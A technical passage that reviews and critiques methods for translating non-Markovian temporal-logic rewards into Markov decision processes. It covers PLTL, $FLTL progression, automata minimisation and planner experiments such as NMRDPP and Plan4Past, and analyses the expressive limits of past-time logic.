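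The third row looks wrong. The table doesn't define $k$, and the formula as printed needs only two copies of each state. The current reward depends on the previous state, but every later reward depends only on the present state and those after it, so one bit is enough and the process grows by a constant factor.

Some other formulas do give polynomial growth. Suppose a robot earns a reward for $g$ if both $a$ and $b$ were true within the last $k$ steps, written $g$ ∧ once$_k$ $a$ ∧ once$_k$ $b$. As with the pills, the tracker only needs to store how long ago each event last happened. This takes at most $(k+1)^2$ memories, and $m$ such events take at most $(k+1)^m$.

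These sizes apply when any state can follow any other. If the original process rules out some transitions, the minimum may be smaller, and Thiébaux and colleagues know of no way to find it that takes much less computation than building the expanded process and counting its states.

### PLTLMIN: keeping only the subformulas that matter

PLTLSIM tracks every subformula in every state. PLTLMIN, the more elaborate translation that Bacchus and colleagues introduced in 1996, first works out which formulas can matter in which state. With $F$ as the set of reward formulas, it computes a set $l(s)$ for each original state $s$ that satisfies

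$$l(s) = F \cup \{\, \text{Reg}(\psi', s') \mid \psi' \in l(s'),\ s' \text{ a successor of } s \,\}.$$

Each set starts as $F$, which covers the rewards at the present step. The algorithm then applies the equation to all states repeatedly until no set changes. The first pass adds the conditions for a reward one step later, obtained by regression through each possible next state. The second pass adds the conditions for a reward two steps later, and so on. PLTLMIN then generates expanded states as PLTLSIM does, but labels each copy of $s$ only with formulas from $l(s)$.

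In the example, the state where only $p$ is true leads only to itself. Regressing $q$ ∧ previously² $p$ through it gives *false*, because $q$ is false there, so its set contains nothing useful beyond the reward formula. That formula is false in all three copies, so the copies merge. The state where both propositions are true also leads only to itself, but regression gives "previously $p$". This formula and the reward formula are enough to distinguish its three copies.

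With a single reward formula, this procedure does reach the minimum. Every formula in $l(s)$ comes from regressing the reward formula through some feasible continuation. If one of these formulas is true after one history and false after another, its continuation earns a reward after only one of them, so the two histories need separate copies.

The argument fails when several formulas carry rewards, because two histories may earn the same total from different formulas. Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2003), in *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, found that PLTLMIN then does not produce a minimal process, and the 2006 paper repeats the finding. They gave the agent a reward $r$ for each of the formulas previously $p_1$, …, previously $p_n$. The total is $r$ times the number of propositions that were true one step ago, but PLTLMIN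 also records which ones were true. In their measurements, the number of copies per state grew linearly with $n$, although at most three were needed.

These figures come from a row of $n$ light switches in which each action flips at most one switch. A state with five switches on could have followed the same state or any of the $n$ states that differ in one switch, and PLTLMIN makes a copy for each of these $n+1$ states. But three copies are enough, because the number of switches that were on can only have been four, five or six. If any state can follow any other, PLTLMIN makes $2^n$ copies, although the minimum is $n+1$.

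A designer can fix this by rewriting the rewards as mutually exclusive formulas, such as "exactly one was on" for $r$ and "exactly two were on" for $2r$. The version Gretton and colleagues give lists the combinations one by one, so its length grows exponentially with $n$.

In the worst case, the storage and the number of passes needed for the preparation grow exponentially with the length of the reward formulas, even if there is only one formula. Each pass also covers every original state. This defeats the purpose of a forward-search planner, which is meant to find a good policy while generating only a small part of the process.

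### \$FLTL progression and blind minimality

For such planners, Thiébaux and colleagues proposed a translation in 2002 that requires no preparation. The memory is a \$FLTL formula that describes the rewards still to come. At each step, progression rewrites it using the present state $s$ and a guess about whether the agent is rewarded now:

- \$ becomes *true* or *false* according to the guess.
- A proposition becomes *true* or *false* according to $s$.
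- For "and" and "or", the algorithm progresses each part separately.
- next $f$ becomes $f$.
- $f$ until $g$ becomes $g' \vee (f' \wedge (f \text{ until } g))$, where $f'$ and $g'$ are the results of progressing $f$ and $g$.

The algorithm first assigns no reward and progresses the old formula with \$ set to *false*. If the result is anything other than *false*, it keeps that result as the new memory. Otherwise, it grants the reward and progresses the old formula again with \$ set to *true*.

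The formula for rewarding the first $p$ is ¬$p$ until ($p$ ∧ \$). In a state where $p$ is false, the right side of "until" becomes *false* and the left side *true*, which gives

$$\textit{false} \vee (\textit{true} \wedge (\neg p \text{ until } (p \wedge \$))).$$

This simplifies to the original formula, so the agent gets no reward and the memory doesn't change. In a state where $p$ is true, both sides become *false* under the first guess. The algorithm therefore grants the reward and tries again with \$ set to *true*, which makes the right side and the whole formula *true*. The memory is now *true*, which can never require another reward. Two possible memories and two original states give the same four expanded states as the one-bit tracker in the last section.

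Two copies of a state count as the same if they give the same reward now and the formulas left after progression are equivalent. In the $q$ ∧ previously² $p$ example, this produces seven expanded states, one more than the minimum, because there are two copies of the state where only $p$ is true. If $q$ became true on the next step, the agent would deserve a reward if $p$ had already been true one step before the present, but not if $p$ had only just become true, so progression keeps the two copies separate. In this process $q$ can never become true from that state, but a translation must examine later states to detect this.

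Thiébaux and colleagues replace $\mu$ with a function $\rho$ that covers all continuations, including those the process can't follow. They call an equivalent MDP blind minimal if every expanded state is reachable and no two copies of the same original state have the same $\rho$. They prove that progression produces a blind minimal MDP for reward-normal formulas, the class to which their method is restricted.

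Because progression doesn't check which future events are possible, it can make the expanded process much larger than necessary. Suppose a robot should earn a reward for $g$ exactly $k$ steps after a command $c$, but $g$ is impossible. No history earns a reward, so the minimal process is the original one. Progression still has to remember which of the last $k$ steps had a command, which can take $2^k$ copies of a state. If $c$ is impossible instead, the formula always progresses to itself and adds no memory, whatever $g$ is.

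In practice, some duplicates can also survive because the software uses fast simplification rules, which don't always recognise that two differently written formulas are equivalent. A test that always did would be at least as hard as theorem proving in temporal logic. The software for past-time formulas takes the same approach.

Thiébaux and colleagues doubted that any method based on PLTL and regression could achieve a useful form of blind minimality without a lot of computation beforehand. A DFA can avoid much of this work, because a program can build and minimise it from the formula without going through the states of the decision process.

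### One automaton per formula

Brafman and colleagues build a DFA for each LTLf or LDLf reward formula and minimise it with the standard algorithm, which merges automaton states that accept exactly the same continuations. They note that this also works for past-time formulas. An expanded state is a tuple $(q_1, \ldots, q_m, s)$, with one automaton state for each of the $m$ formulas and the original state $s$. When the agent acts in $s$, every automaton reads $s$ and the action, and the agent collects the reward $r_i$ for each automaton $i$ that enters an accepting state.

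The paper proves that if each DFA is minimal, no two states of the combined automaton are equivalent, and concludes that the expanded process is minimal too. It also claims that the construction is compositional. To add a reward, the designer minimises one more DFA and attaches it, without changing the others.

The proof requires the combined automaton to track which formulas are satisfied, not only the total reward. Suppose a designer uses the pairs (once $p$ : 1) and (¬ once $p$ : 1). The agent receives 1 at every step, so no memory is necessary, but each DFA still records whether $p$ has been true. Brafman and colleagues acknowledge that further merging is possible if a designer doesn't need to tell the formulas apart.

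Even with a single formula, a minimal automaton doesn't guarantee a minimal process. For the two-state process and the reward once $p$, the DFA has two states, "not yet" and "seen". Each expanded state pairs a process state with the DFA's state before it reads that process state. The product therefore has two copies of $s_1$, where $p$ is true, one for the first visit and one for later visits. Both bring the reward now and at every later step, so they could be merged, reducing the reachable states from four to three. Updating the DFA's state before forming the pair would remove the duplicate. This works here because the reward doesn't depend on the action.

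Minimising the DFAs separately also doesn't account for what is possible in the decision process. In the example where $g$ is impossible, the automaton still keeps track of the last $k$ steps, as progression does.

For forward search, Brafman and colleagues offer three ways to generate the automata. A planner can build them by progression as it searches, which is simple but may leave duplicates, so they don't claim blind minimality for this version. It can minimise them before the search, which usually takes little computation because reward formulas tend to be much smaller than the decision process. Or it can use a more complicated algorithm that builds a minimal automaton during the search, in time quadratic in the automaton's size. They know of no general method that produces minimal automata by progression in linear time, and suspect that \$FLTL does so only for a limited set of formulas.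 The theorem about \$FLTL doesn't contradict this, because it assumes a perfect test for equivalent formulas, and that test is the hard part.

### Adding the machines together

If only the total reward matters, the designer can add up the rewards before minimising. De Giacomo and colleagues do this with reward machines, which output a number at each step instead of accepting or rejecting. A DFA for the pair $(f : r)$ becomes a reward machine that outputs $r$ in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. To add two machines, a program runs them side by side, pairing their states and adding their outputs. It then merges all states that give the same outputs now and on every continuation.

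For (once $p$ : 1) and (¬ once $p$ : 1), the sum shrinks to a single state that always outputs 1. In the light-switch example, the sum records only how many switches were on. States with equal rewards can't always be merged. With (once $a$ : 1) and (once $b$ : 1), an agent that has only seen $a$ and one that has only seen $b$ both receive 1, but if $a$ happens next, the first still receives 1 and the second receives 2.

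The minimised sum is never larger than the product of the separate DFAs, because minimisation starts from that product and only merges states. But the minimised machine no longer shows which formula earned a given reward, and adding a formula means minimising the whole sum again. Blind minimality in \$FLTL is also defined by total rewards alone, so minimising the sum comes close to it using automata.

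A Mealy machine, which attaches rewards to its transitions instead of its states, can reduce the number of states further. It can represent any Markovian reward with a single machine state, because the reward depends only on the process's current state and action, which the machine reads as input. A Moore machine, which attaches rewards to its states, needs a different state for each reward value.

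### Is the saving really factorial?

De Giacomo and colleagues define the overhead of an expanded process as the number of states it adds. They claim that for every $n$ there is a decision process where the separate DFAs cause an overhead of at least order $n!$, while the minimised sum causes an overhead of only order $n$. In their example, the agent can insert or delete one of $n$ propositions at each step. For each $i$ from 1 to $n$, it earns a reward of 1 for the LTLf formula next$^i$ (*only* $p_i$), where *only* $p_i$ means that $p_i$ is true and all the other propositions are false.

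The DFA for formula $i$ has $i+1$ states for waiting, one for success and one for failure. Multiplying the sizes of all $n$ automata gives $(n+3)!/6$ combinations, which is the source of the factorial. But the automata read the same trace, so they all count the same steps, and no run can put one at its second step and another at its fifth. Two combinations are possible before the first formula is decided. After step $t$, for $t$ from 1 to $n$, there are $2^t$, one for each pattern of successes and failures so far. In total, at most

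$$2 + (2 + 4 + \ldots + 2^n) = 2^{n+1}$$

combinations are reachable. The process allows even fewer, because moving from *only* $p_3$ to *only* $p_4$ takes two changes, and the agent can make just one per step. If $n = 10$ and every proposition starts out false, 376 combinations remain. The growth is still exponential, but far below factorial.

For the other half of the claim, the proof describes a machine that outputs 1 at step $i$ if the condition is met there and then moves on. But next$^i$ (*only* $p_i$) is persistent, so under the paper's reward rule, an agent that meets the condition at step $i$ also receives 1 at every later step. The machine must therefore track both the number of conditions met and the number of steps so far. The minimised sum has $1 + (n+1)(n+2)/2$ states, which is quadratic in $n$.

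To get the one-time rewards that the proof describes, the designer has to write next$^i$ (*only* $p_i$ ∧ *last*), where *last* is true only at the final step of a trace. But then every automaton loses its result one step later, and the separate DFAs have only $2n+2$ reachable combinations. The table gives the number of possible memories for $n = 10$, ignoring limits on what the agent can change in one step. The sums are Moore machines.

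| Formulas | All DFA combinations | Reachable DFA combinations | Minimised sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| as printed, rewards repeat | 1,037,836,800 | 2,048 | 67 |
| with *last*, each reward comes at most once | 1,037,836,800 | 22 | 22 |

With the printed formulas, summing the machines still reduces memory from exponential to quadratic. With *last* added, summing does not reduce memory for Moore machines, and using a Mealy machine reduces the number of states from 22 to 12.

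All of these figures are numbers of memories, as in the proof. The paper defines overhead in terms of expanded states, however, and with $2^n$ original states, even a linear number of memories can add exponentially many expanded states.

The paper's comparison for ordinary Markovian rewards also counts combinations of DFA states that can't occur. If a designer writes a separate formula for each state-action pair, each formula has a two-state DFA, and the number of combinations is exponential in the number of pairs. But only one pair can be the most recent, so a process with 100 pairs can reach at most 101 combinations, including the initial one. A Mealy machine still needs only one state.

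## Which translation solved planning problems fastest?

The papers that proposed PLTLSIM, PLTLMIN, PLTLSTR and \$FLTL progression reported no experiments. Gretton, Price and Thiébaux reported the first experiments in 2003 in *NMRDPP*, a paper named after their program, the Non-Markovian Reward Decision Process Planner. The program reads a description of the actions and a list of reward formulas in PLTL or \$FLTL, applies the translation the user chooses, and solves the resulting MDP.

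Their introductory example is a coin that starts on tails. The action *flip* gives heads or tails with equal probability, and *tilt* turns the coin over with probability 0.1. The agent earns 5 for the first head and 1 whenever the last three steps show heads, heads, tails. PLTLMIN expands the two original states into six. The best policy is to tilt after the first head in each run of heads, because tilting will probably keep the coin on heads, and to flip otherwise.

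### Methods and test problems

NMRDPP offers several solvers. Value iteration and policy iteration compute a value for every state. LAO\* is a heuristic search that expands only the states its current best policy can reach. SPUDD works on decision diagrams, which are decision trees with shared branches, so it handles groups of states at once. PLTLSTR requires SPUDD, and the other translations require one of the solvers that list states individually. A variant, PLTLSTR(A), first computes which expanded states the process can reach from the start.

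The tests used random processes and four hand-built ones, each with $n$ propositions that all start out false.

| Process | What the actions do |
|---|---|
| Spudd-Linear | action $i$ makes $p_i$ true and all lower-numbered propositions false |
| Spudd-Expon | action $i$ makes $p_i$ true if all lower-numbered propositions are true, and false otherwise; it then makes the lower-numbered ones false |
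| On/Off | separate actions try to switch each proposition on or off, and can fail |
| Complete | action $i$ makes $p_i$ true with probability $i/(n+1)$ and each other proposition true with probability 0.5 |

The first two, Spudd-Linear and Spudd-Expon, come from earlier work on SPUDD, as its best and worst cases. In Spudd-Linear, the agent can make every proposition true in $n$ steps. Spudd-Expon behaves like a binary counter, so making every proposition true takes $2^n - 1$ steps.

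All these tests ran on a 2.6 GHz Pentium 4 with 500 MB of memory. To keep the comparison simple, Gretton and colleagues gave the planners no knowledge about the problems. LAO\* started with the crudest possible estimate of each state's value, the sum of all the reward values. Withholding this knowledge probably hurt progression and PLTLSTR(A) most, since they can make the best use of it.

### Rewards mattered more than dynamics

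PLTLSIM was ruled out early because it was often ten times slower than PLTLMIN. Minimising its output afterwards didn't help much, because generating the large process had already taken most of the time. Except in a few pathological cases, PLTLMIN's lengthy preparation saved more time than it took.

The methods stayed in about the same order of speed when the dynamics changed, in tests on random processes with six propositions and a reward for whatever state comes at step 6. All of them slowed down slightly as the dynamics became less structured or more uncertain. Gretton (2003), in *Properties of Planning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, adds that ranking the reward types by the size of the expanded process usually gave the same order under different dynamics.

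PLTLSTR did very badly on the step-6 reward in Spudd-Expon, though it was the fastest method for that reward almost everywhere else. The counter can reach only a few states in the first six steps, and after that the reward can never come again. Progression reduces the formula to *true* at that point and needs no more memory. PLTLMIN detects this during its preparation, while PLTLSTR keeps its extra variables throughout.

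The type of reward had a much larger effect. Thiébaux and colleagues identify the fastest and slowest methods for each of four rewards on the hand-built processes with up to 12 propositions, or 4,096 original states.

| Reward | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| all $p_i$ true together for the first time | PLTLSTR(A) | PLTLMIN |
| the $p_i$ in a fixed order from the start | progression | PLTLSTR |
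| some $p_i$ followed at once by $p_{i+1}$ | PLTLSTR | progression |
| all $p_i$ true $n$ steps ago | PLTLSTR | PLTLMIN |

PLTLSTR was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory. For the reward in the last row, that happened once $n$ was large enough, while the slower methods kept running. PLTLMIN, which lists every state, was the slowest for the reward in the first row, even though that reward needs only one bit of memory and the expanded process is therefore small.

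The second row shows the clearest failure of the past-time methods. They break a long sequence of events into separate subformulas and then have to reconstruct the order of the events, whereas progression handles the events one at a time, in order. All the PLTL methods also performed poorly on formulas about what was true $k$ steps ago, or at some or all of the last $k$ steps. Designers need these formulas to express deadlines.

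The wording of a formula also affected solution time. A designer can write "all $p_i$ were true $n$ steps ago" as previously$^n$ $(p_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge p_n)$ or as previously$^n$ $p_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge$ previously$^n$ $p_n$. With $n = 5$, the first has 5 temporal operators and the second has 25. Averaged over all the methods, the second took longer on Complete. Gretton and colleagues plot these averages on a scale that reaches 1,000 seconds, for processes with only about 32 original states.

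### Several equal rewards

When the $n$ formulas "previously $p_1$" to "previously $p_n$" had equal value, PLTLMIN made unnecessary copies, so the size of its expanded process relative to the original grew linearly with $n$. With progression, the expanded process stayed within three times the original size.

Thiébaux and colleagues report this for all the hand-built processes except Spudd-Expon. It can't be right for Complete, where any state can follow any other, so each state needs at least $n+1$ copies. The figures do fit Spudd-Linear, where a state whose lowest-numbered true proposition is $p_i$ needs $i+1$ copies, and the average over all states is just under 3.

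Run times on Complete also favoured progression, and only PLTLSTR(A) overtook it, at large $n$.

### Rare requests and unreachable goals

The experiments used response formulas of the form $g$ ∧ previously$^n$ $c$, which reward a goal $g$ exactly $n$ steps after a trigger $c$. For these formulas, the best method depends on whether the goal or the trigger is unlikely to matter.

On Spudd-Linear, the PLTL methods did well when $g$ was impossible, but progression, which still tracks each $c$, did badly. When $c$ was impossible, progression did well. PLTLMIN and PLTLSTR(A) needed a lot of preparatory computation before they detected that the trigger was irrelevant, and PLTLSTR never detected it.

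Gretton and colleagues then made both $g$ and $c$ possible but rewarded the agent for avoiding one of them. On the On/Off process with six propositions, they added a reward $r$ for every step without $g$ and raised it gradually. Once $r$ was high enough, the agent no longer pursued $g$ under the best policy, and PLTLSTR's run time dropped sharply and stayed low. When they rewarded every step without $c$ instead, progression's run time dropped in the same way. PLTLMIN did not get faster in either case, because it accounts for every policy, including bad ones.

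For a coffee robot, this would favour PLTLSTR if the kitchen is so hard to reach that deliveries are rarely worthwhile, and progression if hardly anyone asks for coffee.

### The Miconic elevator

Thiébaux and colleagues also tested a more realistic problem, based on the Miconic elevator benchmark from classical planning. An elevator must take passengers to their floors, and its only action is to serve a chosen floor. In the simple version, it earns a reward of 50 the first time each passenger arrives. The hard version adds three more rewards. In the table, *up* means that the elevator is on a higher floor than it was one step ago.

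| Reward for passenger $i$ | Amount | PLTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| arriving | 50 | *served* ∧ previously always so far ¬*served* |
| travelling non-stop | 2 | *served* ∧ previously² (¬*boarded* ∧ ¬*served*) |
| having supervisor $j$ on board throughout | 5 | *served* ∧ previously always so far ¬*served* ∧ always so far (*boarded*$_i$ → *boarded*$_j$) |
| travelling only upward | 10 | *served* ∧ previously ¬*served* ∧ (*up* since (*boarded* ∧ previously ¬*boarded*)) |

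Travelling only downward has a matching formula. The last three rewards apply only to passengers who want the service. In the tests, one passenger wanted non-stop travel, a third of the passengers needed supervision, and half cared about direct travel.

In the simple version, PLTLSTR(A) was the fastest on small problems but soon ran out of memory, and progression eventually became the fastest. The PLTL methods keep separate copies of a state according to which passengers have just arrived, even when the rewards are the same, and PLTLMIN's process was exactly as large as PLTLSIM's. Combining progression with LAO\* and a simple estimate reduced the number of states and, on larger problems, the run time. The estimate was 50 for each passenger still to be served, discounted by one step.

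In the hard version, PLTLSIM and PLTLSTR quickly ran out of memory, and progression was again the fastest. Its process was only slightly smaller than PLTLMIN's, so Thiébaux and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the time PLTLMIN spends on minimisation.

However, if the planner ran the \$FLTL formulas as printed, progression had an easier specification to satisfy in this comparison than the PLTL methods did. The printed formula for upward travel starts a new check at every step where the passenger is on board. A passenger who rides down and then up to their floor therefore still brings the reward, because the check that starts at the last stop covers only the upward part. Together with its downward counterpart, the formula rewards every direct-travel passenger on arrival, whatever the route.

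The elevator problems were all very small. By comparison, PropPlan, an optimal classical planner, had solved hard Miconic problems with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds on a much weaker machine. Each point in the results for the simple version also comes from only one random problem.

The results are better evidence of why each method slows down than of which would be fastest today. Memory limits of 500 MB or 1 GB decided several comparisons. All the run times come from a single implementation, and its developers thought it could handle temporal formulas faster. One of them, Thiébaux, had also helped design the progression method.

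NMRDPP can also use temporal formulas to prune the search. The designer writes a formula that good plans should satisfy, and the planner abandons any path on which progression reduces the formula to *false*. In the 2004 probabilistic planning competition, which had only Markovian rewards, NMRDPP used such formulas and reached the goal in every run of six problems about stacking blocks and moving packages. It couldn't solve any of the six without them.

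### Planners that can't see the reward coming

By 2017, the leading MDP planners relied on sampling. UCT, the best-known method, simulates many possible futures and spends more time on the promising ones. In *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues combined this kind of planner with temporal rewards by adding a DFA for each reward formula to the MDP. They wrote the formulas in LTLf, but the method also accepts PLTL.

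Even with a small expanded process, a planner has little to guide it if the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence, because most simulated futures earn nothing. Camacho and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. They based these rewards on how close the DFA is to an accepting state.

In one test, a student earned a reward for passing every course in an order that respected the prerequisites. Four configurations of the planner PROST each attempted every problem 30 times. Without shaping, the best configuration succeeded twice with 12 courses, and none succeeded with 16. With shaping, every configuration succeeded in all 30 attempts at both problems. A basic version of UCT went from no successes without shaping to 29 or 30 with it.

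The other test was a wildfire on a nine-cell grid, with a reward of 100 for each cell that never burned for more than two turns in a row. PROST ran out of memory without shaping, but with it averaged between 617 and 637 out of a possible 900, compared with 263 for doing nothing.

### Plan4Past and pure-past goals

More recent work on past-time planning has focused on goals, which are formulas that a plan either satisfies or doesn't. De Giacomo and colleagues extended their construction, which adds a variable for each "previously" formula, into a system called Plan4Past. It turns a past-time goal into an ordinary planning problem that existing planners can solve.

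Tests on deterministic problems compared the past-time translation with two systems for equivalent LTLf goals, all using the planner LAMA. The two systems were Exp, which builds an automaton before the search starts, and Poly, which simulates one by inserting extra actions into the plan. With 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem, coverage was as follows:

| Problems | Number | Plan4Past | Exp | Poly |
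|---|---|---|---|---|
| goals from earlier research | 32 | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| new, harder goals | 120 | 90 | 60 | 16 |

On the older goals, Plan4Past was on average about 5 to 15 times faster than Poly, whose plans consisted mostly of the extra actions. On the new goals, Plan4Past solved all 21 block-stacking problems, which had up to 30 blocks and plans of up to 652 actions, while the other two systems solved one each. Exp matched Plan4Past on the elevator problems and solved 8 of the new production-scheduling problems to Plan4Past's 7. Plan4Past's developers wrote the new goals in past-time logic first and then translated them into LTLf, which may have favoured their system.

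De Giacomo and colleagues also adapted Plan4Past to problems where an action can have several possible outcomes, with no probabilities assigned to them. Of 333 such problems, Plan4Past solved 252 with one planner and 159 with another, while a system that builds an automaton for the LTLf goal solved 166. The choice of planner mattered about as much as the choice of translation.

The automaton-based system did better when a long formula had a simple meaning. For goals that require a rover to complete at least one of many tasks, the automaton is tiny, and the system solved all 40 problems, while Plan4Past solved 37 with its better planner. On the problems that every system solved, the automaton-based system took about 3 seconds on average and Plan4Past took about 27, because Plan4Past adds variables according to how the formula is written.

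Plan4Past had much less trouble with long sequences of events, which the PLTL methods in NMRDPP handled badly. With its better planner, it solved all 30 nondeterministic problems that required building as many as 24 towers in a fixed order. But Plan4Past only has to find some way of reaching the goal, while NMRDPP has to weigh probabilities and rewards to find the best policy.

*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) brings past-time formulas back to Markov decision processes (MDPs), for objectives over infinite runs. Its method builds on DFAs for formulas over finite traces and produces an automaton that standard MDP algorithms can use.

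## Which behaviours can past-time logic express?

Every PLTL formula has an equivalent DFA, so every set of histories that PLTL defines is regular, meaning that a finite-state machine can recognise it. PLTL can define only the star-free regular sets. LTLf and first-order logic over finite histories define exactly the same sets as PLTL, so a designer who switches from PLTL to LTLf can express the same behaviours, although the translated formula may be much longer.

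### What star-free means

*The Expressive Power of Linear-time Temporal Logic* (Kumar, 2006) defines a star-free expression as a regular expression that cannot use the star but may use "not", which matches every history that a given pattern doesn't.

"Not" can replace many uses of the star. Let *any* stand for all histories, including the empty one. A history without coffee would normally be (¬*coffee*)\*, but "not (*any*; *coffee*; *any*)" describes the same thing. The formula ¬*coffee* since *request* then corresponds to

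*any*; *request*; not (*any*; *coffee*; *any*).

Suppose a robot moves either left or right at each step. Its moves alternate exactly when it never makes the same move twice in a row, so this behaviour can be described without a star, although it too seems to need one. The PLTL formula is always so far ¬((*left* ∧ previously *left*) ∨ (*right* ∧ previously *right*)).

First-order logic describes histories using "there is a step", "for every step" and "this step is earlier than that one". PLTL is easy to translate into first-order logic. For example, "$f$ since $g$" means that $g$ was true at some step and $f$ has been true at every later step up to now. Translating first-order logic into PLTL is harder. Hans Kamp proved in his 1968 doctoral thesis that a temporal logic with both since and until can express everything first-order logic can about points on a time line. In 1980, Gabbay, Pnueli,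 Shelah and Stavi showed that the future operators alone are enough for formulas evaluated at the start. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck stated the result for past-time formulas and star-free sets in 1985.

*Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) derives the past-time case by reversing the histories. It takes a first-order description and swaps "earlier" and "later", so that the new description fits the same histories read backward. It then translates the new description into LTLf and replaces every "next" with "previously" and every "until" with "since". The resulting PLTL formula is true of exactly the histories that fit the original description.

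Mixing past and future operators adds no expressive power either. Dov Gabbay's separation theorem, from the 1980s, shows that any mixed formula is equivalent to a combination of parts that each concern only the past, only the present or only the future. At the last step of a history there are no future steps, so the future parts have fixed truth values and can be removed. For example, once (*request* ∧ next *coffee*), evaluated at the last step, is equivalent to once (*coffee* ∧ previously *request*).

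### Why PLTL can't count in twos

Thiébaux and colleagues give a simple regular behaviour that PLTL can't express: $p$ has been true at every step, and the number of steps is even. A DFA needs only three states for this: "even so far", "odd so far" and "failed". The table shows what happens on a history where $p$ is always true.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| previously $p$ | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
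| $p$ ∧ ¬ previously³ $p$ | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| even number of steps with $p$ | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The two PLTL formulas change at most once and then settle, but the last row never does. In fact, every PLTL formula settles on a history that repeats the same state. If it contains $k$ "previously" operators, its truth value stays the same from step $k$ onward. The proof builds the formula up from its parts:

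- A proposition has the same value at every step.
- "Not" and "and" can't cause a change once their parts have settled.
- "Previously $f$" copies the value of $f$ one step late, so it settles at most one step later.
- Suppose $f$ and $g$ have both settled by step $k$. If $g$ has settled on true, so has "$f$ since $g$". If both have settled on false, so has "$f$ since $g$". If only $f$ has settled on true, "$f$ since $g$" keeps whatever value it has at step $k$.

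A formula for "even" would have to change at every step forever, so there isn't one.

Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, gave a similar proof for future-time logic. His example is a program that must check some condition at every second step and may also check it at other steps. A formula that requires a check at step 0 and then makes checking and not checking alternate is too strict, because a program that checks at every step would violate it. Kamp had called logics like his own "expressively complete", but Wolper thought the term was a poor choice for computer science because these logics cannot express such simple properties.

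The limit depends on which propositions the state contains. If a clock makes *even* true at every second step, the formula always so far (*even* → *check*) expresses that *check* has held at each of those steps. But the designer has then added one bit of memory by hand.

Gretton uses an equivalent description of the star-free sets as the noncounting regular sets. A regular set is noncounting if there is some number $n$ such that a history containing a stretch repeated $n$ times in a row belongs to the set exactly when the same history with $n+1$ repetitions does. This gives a mechanical test, because in the minimal DFA of a star-free set, repeating the same stretch of input never sends the machine around a cycle of two or more states. In the DFA for "even", repeating a single $p$ sends the machine around such a cycle, so "even" is not star-free.

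Gretton's everyday example of counting is a traffic light that stays red for a fixed number of steps, then green for a fixed number, and so on. PLTL can describe this, however, if the colour is part of the state. In a cycle of three red steps, two green and one orange, for example, the last three colours always determine the next one. But PLTL can't express a reward for every second green phase, because that requires counting cycles in twos.

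### As many steps left as right

Some behaviours require unbounded memory to track. Thiébaux and colleagues mention a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and right. A tracker with 100 memory states must be in the same state after two different numbers of left steps between 0 and 100. If the robot then takes enough steps to the right to match the smaller number, the tracker ends in the same state in both cases, though only one should be rewarded. The same argument applies to any finite number of states, so no DFA recognises the set of histories with equal numbers of left and right steps, and neither PLTL nor any other logic that translates into DFAs can define it.

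The same reward may still be easy to write for a particular decision process. If the robot moves along a corridor of ten cells and never bumps into the ends, it has taken equally many steps in both directions exactly when it is back where it started, so the reward is Markovian. The theorems concern all sequences of states, but a designer only needs a formula that is right for the sequences the process allows.

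### What dynamic logic adds

LDLf can define every regular set because its patterns may use the star freely. The formula $\langle (p;\ p)^* \rangle\, \textit{end}$ is true when $p$ has held at every step and the number of steps is even. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a past-time counterpart, PLDLf, in which $\langle\!\langle \rho \rangle\!\rangle f$ means that some stretch of the history, read backward from the present, matches $\rho$ and leads to a point where $f$ is true. The same behaviour becomes

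$$\langle\!\langle (p;\ p)^* \rangle\!\rangle\, \textit{start}.$$

The printed definition mistakenly places *start* at step 0, so no pattern ever reads the first state. For the theorem to hold, *start* must come just before step 0, as *end* in LDLf comes just after the last step.

PLDLf, LDLf, regular expressions and monadic second-order logic all have the same expressive power. Monadic second-order logic extends first-order logic with statements about sets of steps, such as "there is a set that contains step 0 and every second step after it". That set in effect serves as the missing *even* proposition.

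Brafman and colleagues illustrate LDLf with a physician who should alternate between checking a patient and updating the patient's record, and should upload the updated records to a server from time to time and always at the end:

$$\langle\, ((\textit{check};\ \textit{update})^*;\ \textit{upload})^* \,\rangle\, \textit{end}$$

This behaviour is star-free if the physician does exactly one of the three things at each step. Brafman and colleagues express it with a five-part LTLf formula. In PLTL, *upload* ∧ always so far (*update* ↔ previously *check*) is enough. This formula requires an update at the step right after each check and at no other time, and an upload at the last step.

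They add that there may be no LTLf formula if the three conditions can overlap, "as in the limit case" where all three are *true*. That example fails because a single upload step can then match anything. The pattern therefore accepts every history and is equivalent to the formula *true*. A better example is a state that records only whether the physician is with a patient. Checking and updating then both appear as being with a patient, and uploading appears as not being with one. The pattern requires every unbroken stretch with a patient to last an even number of steps, which neither LTLf nor PLTL can express.

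### Does \$FLTL define the same behaviours?

In 2006, Thiébaux and colleagues left open whether \$FLTL can represent the same behaviours as PLTL. Gretton answered half of the question in 2014 by proving that \$FLTL, like PLTL, can't define counting behaviours. The proof covers formulas built with the four safe operations (delay, condition, loop and union).

The result extends to all reward-normal formulas. For these, a history earns the reward exactly when withholding the reward at its last step, while giving it at every other step, would make the formula false. This is an ordinary future-time condition with \$ as one more proposition, so the rewarded histories form a star-free set.

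For formulas built with the four operations, the answer to the full question is no, because they can't express the alternation of left and right steps. Delay adds a step at the front, condition restricts the first step, and loop puts any number of steps of one kind in front. Each resulting behaviour is therefore a finite union of chains, where each link stands for either one step or any number of steps of some kind. If an alternating history has more steps than its chain has links, some repeating link must cover a left step and the right step next to it. That link allows left and right steps in any order, so the formula also rewards a history with an extra left step there, which no longer alternates.

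The formula

(next \$) until ((*left* ∧ next *left*) ∨ (*right* ∧ next *right*))

does reward every alternating history of two or more steps. It is reward-normal, but it has temporal operators to the right of "until", which the four operations don't allow. The safe operations therefore exclude some sensible behaviours altogether, as well as some ways of wording them. Gretton's paper doesn't settle whether reward-normal formulas in general can define every star-free set.

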